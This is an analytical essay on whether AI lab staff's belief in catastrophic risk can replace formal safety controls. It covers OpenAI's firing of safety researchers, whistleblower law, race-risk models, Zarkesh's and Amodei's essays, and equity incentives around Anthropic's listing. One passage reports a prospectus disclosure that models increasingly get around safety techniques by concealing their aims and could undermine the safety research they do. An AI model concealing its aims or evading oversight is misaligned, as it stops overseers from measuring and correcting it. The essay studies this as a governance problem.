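Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. According to the letter the three published on 8 October, Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

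Chan reported that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR. Constantin reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and discovered that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for the nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, used a setting that deletes messages automatically.

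The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

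Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which partly means ensuring that people can still oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, senior staff knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

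Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts while OpenAI withholds the details. A company whose models could be dangerous needs to protect its secrets, and it can't let each researcher decide what to share in disappearing messages. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", which would make it hard for anyone to know what was forbidden. Both accounts could be partly true if there were real breaches of policy that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

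Their former colleagues can't tell either. Wang said the message to them was that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Staff who believe that will be less willing to object, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company.

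Korbak and colleagues described the freedom to work with outside experts without fear as "an essential safety mechanism". This resembles mission-driven self-governance, but their case shows its weakness, because the freedom rested on unwritten norms that they believed managers had changed without telling anyone. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organizations, so that a written rule would protect the culture.

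### What voice needs in order to work

Staff need enough information to object to something specific. The two employees who wrote about monitoring had that information, whereas most of those who signed the 2023 letter didn't know why the board had acted. Fear of AI doesn't provide this information. A company can provide it by showing test results to people outside the team preparing a release, and a rule requiring this is a formal control.

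Staff who object also need protection, which American law mostly fails to give them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers whistleblowers. Private employees are generally protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous AI model may break no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking. It is unclear whether any law would have protected the two OpenAI employees if they had taken their worry about monitoring to a government agency.

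California's SB 53 protects disclosures about AI safety, but only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues supported these proposals but thought they still left gaps.

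Even under a good law against retaliation, someone has to establish why a company fired an employee. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observed that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. Employees who know this may stay silent even when the law forbids retaliation.

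Acting in a large group can protect staff where the law doesn't. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers, but its board could not have replaced 700 employees. Large protests are hard to start, though. If each of 100 worried employees would sign a protest only after ten colleagues had signed, nobody would sign. The two big letters avoided this problem because senior people supported them. In the OpenAI episodes, no large group of staff forced the company to delay a model that its leaders wanted to release. Staff would have to be able to do this for their belief in AI risk to substitute for formal safety controls.

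Finally, someone must be obliged to answer staff objections. By 2024 OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Staff can report a concern to a hotline, but the project can continue before anyone responds. Outside pressure has the same limitation if nobody can compel a reply. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about its security incidents in the summer of 2026, and the company's answer of 31 August did not mention the two employees' earlier warnings. He and 19 other House Democrats wrote again on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, but their letter did not have the force of a subpoena.

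A company could create the obligation itself by requiring a named person outside the product team to answer any specific safety objection in writing before the test or release went ahead. The rule would need a short deadline so that one stubborn employee could not stop all work indefinitely. Under such a rule, OpenAI might still have run its tests on time, but someone independent of the release schedule would first have had to examine the monitoring and sign a statement that it was good enough.

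## Why fear of catastrophe can argue for building faster

Staff who are free to object to a risky project may still support it, even if they expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Their decision depends partly on who they think would take the lead if their company slowed down. A researcher who trusts her colleagues to be careful and thinks competitors are reckless can sincerely conclude that staying ahead is safest.

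### When racing looks like the safer choice

Suppose that a company and one rival are competing to build a very powerful AI. Let *w* be the chance that the company leads, *r* the risk of a catastrophe if it does, and *s* the risk if the rival leads. The total risk is

*wr* + (1 − *w*)*s*.

In an invented example, the company has a 60% chance of leading if it races, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it leads. Slowing down cuts its own risk to 8%, but also cuts its chance of leading to 40%. The example shows how the choice depends on the rival.

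| | *w* | *r* | Total risk if *s* = 0.20 | Total risk if *s* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.108 |
| Slowing | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.104 |

Slowing down makes the company's own work safer, but it makes the world safer only if the rival's risk, *s*, is below 14%. Above that, it makes the world more dangerous. Two colleagues could agree about everything inside their own company and still disagree about whether to slow down, because one puts the rival's risk at 12% and the other at 20%. Neither can measure that risk, since it depends on how carefully other people will build a model that doesn't exist yet.

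Someone who thinks AI is twice as dangerous has a stronger reason to race, provided they think it is twice as dangerous no matter who builds it. If every risk in the first case doubles, racing gives a risk of 0.280 and slowing gives 0.304. Racing still looks safer, and its advantage doubles from 1.2 percentage points to 2.4.

Fear about the company's own work, by contrast, is a reason to slow down. If staff raised their estimate of the risk from racing from 10% to 12% and changed nothing else, the two options would tie at 0.152, and any higher estimate would favour slowing down. Surveys about how dangerous AI is in general don't separate this fear from distrust of rivals, which favours racing. A hold point requires evidence only about the company's own model, so passing it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the competition.

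### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after he resigned, Zarkesh (2026) said he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

He believes that Anthropic began with the sincere idea that the people developing advanced AI should understand its risks and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks that it selects altruistic employees and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and find it easier to justify compromising on safety principles to do so. He was gradually disturbed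 by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do any capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, as desirable. He adds that Anthropic weakened safety policies because of competition, citing its removal of a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also cites its reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, under which it does not store a business customer's data. Stored data presumably makes misuse easier to detect.

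Zarkesh arrived more than three years after Anthropic's founding, so he can't have witnessed the earliest of these stages. Amodei also describes the latest stage more cautiously. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". This suggests that the strategy was still changing when Zarkesh left, but it doesn't refute his claim about what people inside the company had come to want.

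The letter's discussion of Anthropic's rivals matters most for the substitution claim. Anthropic largely justifies pushing the frontier by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make its own speed harder to defend on safety grounds. In the example above, its staff would have a motive to keep their estimate of *s* above 14%.

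Zarkesh describes a similar pressure on individuals. Someone whose identity rests on altruism finds it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and a more favorable view of competitors makes that possibility harder to dismiss. He writes that he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

Distrust of OpenAI can be justified even when people have a motive for it. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave safety too little weight. Zarkesh acknowledges that the distrust has historical reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter. The Hugging Face break-in gave Anthropic's staff a more recent reason.

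Some of OpenAI's leaders share Anthropic's fear. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both binding rules and voluntary steps to slow down. But shared fear would not end the race if each company thought the other was the reckless one. By the same reasoning, each would conclude that it had to stay ahead, and at least one would be wrong about which company was more careful.

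Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, similarly suggests that Anthropic understands the danger better than OpenAI, and that this understanding has led it to think it must build superintelligence first. His view appears in Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, a Russian-language account of his resignation. Two people who quit are a small and unrepresentative sample, but if they are right, the company whose shared belief in the danger is stronger also has a better argument for continuing to build.

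Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of AI's risks. He also praises its recent sacrifices, including its decision to give outside evaluators access inside the company.

He weighs these against the ways he thinks Anthropic has sped up the race. In his view, it has advanced the frontier itself and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He thinks it has also helped Chinese developers through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and that its hawkish attitude to competitors and China has hampered cooperation. He doesn't quantify any of this, so his conclusion about Anthropic's net effect is a personal judgement.

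Zarkesh wants more trust between the companies. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and which companies usually guard closely. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch". He concedes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on the measure to favour its own position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to harm. IT之家 reported that he criticized Amodei for giving the disclosure a single sentence and urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to any shared limit that would make it lose its position, and might not be able to tell whether it was objecting for safety or competitive reasons.

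### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026) published his fullest defence of the strategy, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, the day before Zarkesh's letter became public, so it answers this general line of criticism rather than the letter itself. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and then spreading them through something like market forces, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that other companies can adopt published safety techniques and may copy practices that attract good staff, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee all the companies.

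Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In the comparison, this means that the company's behaviour can reduce *s*. Suppose that the more careful rival, at 12%, would improve to 10% by copying a leading competitor. The total risk from racing would fall from 0.108 to 0.100, below the 0.104 from slowing down. A race to the top could therefore justify staying ahead of even a fairly careful rival. But this calculation assumes that a company that slowed down would have no good influence.

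There is some evidence that Anthropic influences its competitors. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical analysis, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI announced its own in November. Amodei would predict that order, but OpenAI had already brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and the White House had urged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped without being the main cause.

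The recruitment evidence is weaker because it comes from Amodei's own experience and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the practice but points out that candidates who need to seem a good cultural fit may give whatever reasons Anthropic wants to hear. Other companies would then get a false impression of what attracts talent.

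Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic, by competing to build superintelligence while promoting safety, encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Zarkesh also doubts the method, arguing that leading by example loses much of its force when other companies no longer trust the one setting the example, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

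Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field. It is less clear how far ahead a company needs to be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which he told the critic Nathan Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. In November he added that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. These statements make a decent case for staying close enough to the frontier to be taken seriously, but a much weaker one for being first. They fit the earlier strategy of staying near the frontier better than the one Zarkesh says replaced it.

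Calvin had also criticized Anthropic for saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and several other things better.

Amodei defends the company's record by pointing to decisions that lost it money or part of its lead, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The most recent of these decisions was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to areas such as alignment.

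These decisions are evidence that worried people at a leading company do not always choose speed. Nobody had forced Anthropic to wait, and its rivals had not agreed to wait with it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI may be much smaller, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Lifland expected that this practice, if continued, would delay the full automation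 of AI research by about two weeks. His figures come from an uncertain forecasting model, but they suggest that a company can make a sacrifice its competitors notice without gaining much time for safety.

Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise sounds sincere, but it does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. Staff could become steadily more frightened without reaching it, as long as they still thought their own company was safer than the alternative.

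### When rivals respond to each other

The comparison treats the rival's risk as fixed, but a rival that sees the company racing may cut its own testing to keep up. If this raised the more reckless rival's risk from 20% to 23%, the total risk from racing would be 15.2%, the same as from slowing down. Any larger increase would make racing the worse choice. The race to the top therefore depends on the company's example improving the rival's behaviour more than competition worsens it.

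Being ahead also helps only if the leader can use the time for safety work without falling behind. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use this way. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, *r* and *s* are both high, and it matters much less which company is in front.

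*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which every team responds to the others. Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

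Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose that a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. The cost is an extra *ε* of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

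safety level = *μ*/(*en*),

or when the teams take full precautions, if this formula gives 1 or more.

With *μ* = 1, two teams with maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five teams, the risk is 80% at maximum enmity and still 60% at half that level.

Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, and none considers any outcome worse than a disaster. Their accurate beliefs still don't prevent one. The model is very simple, with a single winner and no chance to learn from smaller accidents, so its percentages are a poor guide to real companies. It does support Zarkesh's view that hostility between the companies is itself a source of danger.

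The teams in the model are all equally careful, and enmity leads them to cut corners because they dislike the thought of someone else succeeding. This is not quite the distrust he describes. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is closer to enmity, while distrust of OpenAI's safety work is closer to the earlier comparison, in which only the chance of a catastrophe counts. Either motive could push a worried company to go faster.

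Knowing more also makes the model's race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind. By this reasoning, OpenAI's release of its perplexity losses could increase the danger if competitors used the figures only to see how close they were. But Armstrong and colleagues observe that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

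An agreement would let both companies slow down together. In the first example, suppose this kept the company's chance of leading at 60% and cut both risks by a fifth, to 8% and 16%. The total risk would be 0.112, lower than if the company raced or slowed down alone. Amodei's September plan relies on this kind of coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide, and he acknowledges that some of it would need government support.

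In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that preserved the current order would suit whichever company was in front, so its rivals have reason to examine the terms closely. Each company would also gain by secretly carrying on while the others waited. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, because they could check what a company was doing without trusting its motives.

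## Commercial pressure, equity and growth in headcount

Even if a company's staff thought well of every rival, they could still have reasons to hurry, because the company has bills to pay and they own part of it. Investors and customers limit what managers can do. Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to judge risks optimistically. As the company grows, it also hires people who took the job for reasons other than concern about AI risk. These pressures can weaken the staff's shared belief in the risk, or its effect on decisions, even when everyone is honest about their fears.

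Anthropic is the best current case, because its staff talk most openly about extinction and its shares now trade publicly. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

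### What investors and customers can rule out

Public shareholders can't simply replace Anthropic's leaders if they dislike a cautious decision. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares, describes a voting structure that gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

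These arrangements stop investors from outvoting the founders, but Anthropic still has to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and continued growth would shorten that period considerably, but the commitments make sense only if Anthropic keeps selling much more AI. Even if its leaders sincerely wanted a long pause, contracts they had already signed could make it ruinous.

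A short delay is easier to afford. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, about a sixth of the commitments. Amodei's account of the pretraining delay appeared less than two weeks after the company priced its shares. So a listed company with impatient investors can still choose to wait, at least briefly.

Investors also influence a company through what it tells them to expect. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he read it, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its plan for pacing AI only if the whole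 industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz is a persistent critic of the company, and prospectuses are cautious documents. Still, people who bought shares on that description would have some reason to complain if Anthropic later slowed down alone.

Anthropic gave up a very large customer on principle when it refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it listed, and it warned investors that the dispute could put off other customers.

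Anthropic seems to have found quieter commercial pressure harder to resist. Mowshowitz mentioned data retention among the company's difficulties in the third quarter. Some customers don't want Anthropic to store their data, which may help explain the reversal on zero data retention that Zarkesh criticized. Staff could recognize and oppose the Pentagon's single, conspicuous demand, but they have no comparable moment to object when customers quietly choose another supplier.

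### Extinction as a risk to investors

A company selling shares must disclose what could make the investment fail, and Anthropic lists its own technology among those risks. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus deal with risks, according to Nolan. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It adds that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

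Anthropic could probably have used blander language, so the warnings are some evidence that belief in AI risk still has influence there. They are much weaker evidence of restraint. Disclosing a danger makes a company harder to sue if the harm occurs, so a company worried only about lawsuits would have reason to write similar warnings.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) wrote that Anthropic devoted that many words to risks to investors but said little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover these public risks. Investors who dislike the risks can decline to buy the shares, but the public has no such choice.

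Anthropic discloses that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned models could undermine this work, and that it could lose sight of parts of its operations as it relies more on them. It also reports that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Even employees who are terrified of AI can be careful only about work they can see, so their fear will prevent fewer mistakes if models do more of the work and hide more of what they are doing.

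### What a delay costs a shareholder

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. Employees typically earn it over several years, a process called vesting, and lose the unvested part if they leave. Jacob Coxon still had unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic. An employee with more unvested equity gives up more by resigning over a disagreement.

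A stock market listing usually adds a lockup, a period during which existing holders may not sell. Canelakes reported that most holders of Anthropic shares face a lockup of up to 180 days, while the co-founders face one of up to a year, with some of their shares released earlier. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January, well before most staff can sell. Staff will judge the early signs of danger in that model while their savings are tied to the company's share price, much as OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Once the lockup ends, those who sell will have less money at stake in each decision and enough to quit comfortably. The listing may therefore bias judgement most in its first months and make some staff more independent later.

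Suppose an employee holds $5 million of shares and a safety delay would cut the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $250,000. She might still argue for it, but she would have a strong motive to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. A 5% fall is not an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading.

She would die in a catastrophe too, which gives her a selfish reason to favour caution, but that reason would rarely outweigh a loss of $250,000. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. At that rate, if she cared only about herself, she would favour a delay that cost her $250,000 only if it cut her chance of death by at least 2.5 percentage points. Very few single delays could do that. Even if she valued her life five times as highly, the delay would have to cut the risk by at least half a percentage point.

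The calculation changes if a shareholder counts everyone else who would die, because then even a tiny reduction in risk justifies the cost. So shared belief in the danger is not enough to make her cautious. She also has to care about other people and keep them in mind when interpreting ambiguous test results.

### Why donation pledges leave a bias

Many of Anthropic's employees care about other people, and about half take part in its equity donation programme. According to Canelakes, the company matches pledged shares three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. An employee who has helped colleagues plan their donations wrote that the three-for-one match covers up to half of a person's equity, and the one-for-one match up to a quarter.

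Employees who have promised to give shares away still have a reason to care about the price, because the company pays its match in shares and the value of the donation therefore depends on the price. The table shows what happens to the employee with $5 million if she pledges the maximum under each arrangement.

| Pledge | Shares she keeps | Shares for charity, including the match | Combined loss if the price falls 5% |
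|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0 | $250,000 |
| A quarter, matched one for one | $3.75 million | $2.5 million | $312,500 |
| Half, matched three for one | $2.5 million | $10 million | $625,000 |

Pledging half cuts her personal loss from the delay from $250,000 to $125,000, but her chosen charities lose $500,000. If she values a dollar for them as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge makes the delay two and a half times as costly to her. She may also find it easier to trust her wish to avoid the charities' loss, because it isn't selfish.

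Canelakes cited a TechCrunch estimate that employees across the company had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would attract roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. Anthropic also put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a set baseline. The fund's value can therefore rise faster than the share price, which gives anyone who hopes the money will be used for good another reason to want the company to grow.

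The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic described these pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Because the pledges can be revoked, the founders still have a personal interest in those shares as well as a charitable one. A binding pledge would remove only the personal interest.

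Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He believed there was a double-digit chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. A commenter on his announcement asked why he was comfortable accepting equity, arguing that someone who may have to judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose huge sums by doing so.

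Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that it could bias safety evaluations, and that even without bias, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best for the world. But the money was too much to turn down casually. He wanted to donate some of it, and he also cared about his security, his freedom and helping his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed.

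Another Anthropic employee wrote that equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge of half of it and couldn't remember thinking about their equity when arguing for something commercially costly. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably suspect a bias, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distorted judgement far more than equity did.

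The employee also argued that, even without owning any shares, they would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues had pledged so much to similar causes. This may well be true, and it makes the problem harder to solve. A company could remove the personal financial conflict by paying its safety staff in cash, which Carlsmith mentioned as a possible policy, but they could still want the company to succeed so that their colleagues' donations would save lives.

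An outside reviewer with no financial stake and no attachment to those donations would be in a better position to judge a delay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust partly reflects this by requiring financially disinterested trustees. However, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they hold the most equity.

### What auditors and bankers believed

People with a conflict of interest often don't realize that it has affected them. In 2010 Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman reported experiments in which participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an auditor working for one of them, and estimated the company's value. Their estimates favoured their own side even in private judgements where the experimenters rewarded accuracy, which suggests that the participants believed them. If equity affects AI staff in the same way, asking them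 whether they are sincere will not reveal the bias.

Laboratory roles are artificial, so evidence from people's own finances is useful. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines what mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, the bundling of loans into investments that can be sold, did with their own homes before the 2008 crash. If these managers knew that house prices were about to collapse, they had good reason to sell, or at least to avoid buying more.

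The researchers picked 400 managers from people registered for an industry conference in early 2006 and compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. They used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

Between 2004 and 2006, the managers increased their exposure to housing rather than selling before the crash, especially by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York. Overall, their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers. After prices fell, they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

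This is decent evidence that the managers believed in the market they were helping to inflate, but it doesn't establish that money caused the belief. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that it may have been impossible for anyone to identify the bubble from the information available, and they couldn't see whether the managers had protected themselves through other investments. Their results are consistent with bad incentives distorting beliefs, but also with other explanations.

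Unlike these managers, AI staff already say that their industry is dangerous. But a person can fear future superintelligence and still be too optimistic about the product that supports the share price today. Hubinger may well be right that existing models pose little risk, but this is the kind of judgement that equity is most likely to bias, and each release depends on it.

Bank chief executives had even more to lose than the managers, but their large personal stakes evidently did not make them cautious enough. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that chief executives did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and found no evidence that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. They lost a great deal of money as a result. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders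 did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

Economists disagree about whether pay encouraged the risks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that bank chiefs' incentives couldn't be blamed for the crisis. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* contrasts this with the view that pay rewarded excessive risk-taking at the expense of long-term shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues, for example, found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had regularly cashed out equity before the crisis and did well overall despite their later losses. The disagreement depends largely on whether one counts only the shares executives still held or also those they had already sold.

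Both accounts weaken the claim that staff belief can substitute for formal controls. On Fahlenbrach and Stulz's account, people with a great deal to lose can sincerely misjudge a danger, while on their critics' account, people can profit from taking a risk before the damage appears. An employee of an AI company who sells shares after the lockup could profit this way, since a model's worst effects might come years after its release had raised the share price. On either account, owning shares aligns an employee's interests only with those of other shareholders, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own no shares.

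### Hiring people who came for other reasons

Anthropic began in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had more than 5,000 employees by the time of the listing. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

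A company spokesperson answered that "we remain true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, stressed its "safety-first" culture in her listing-day speech. Neither statement shows how many recent recruits share the founders' fears. Five sources can't establish that either, particularly if people who were unhappy with the changes were more willing to talk. Anthropic could help by publishing an anonymous staff survey with results broken down by year of hiring.

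Growth in headcount will probably dilute staff belief in AI risk somewhat. Someone who joined a small, uncertain company in 2021 probably cared about its mission, because more secure jobs were available. A company worth more than a trillion dollars also attracts people who want the pay, the prestige or the technical work, and interviewers can't easily tell them apart from people who believe in the mission. Ouchi thought new members needed years to absorb a clan's traditions, and a company that grows this fast has many newcomers and relatively few people to teach them.

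Suppose a company starts with 300 people, of whom 90% are seriously concerned about catastrophe, and then hires 4,700 more, of whom 50% are. The number of concerned staff rises from 270 to 2,620, but their share falls to 52% without anyone changing their mind.

Whether this dilution matters depends on how belief is supposed to restrain the company. If one person can expose a scandal, the larger company is safer because almost ten times as many people might do it. Dilution also matters less among senior employees if, as Marks believes, they worry more than junior ones. But senior employees can't examine every piece of work in a company of 5,000, so teams have to provide much of the everyday care themselves.

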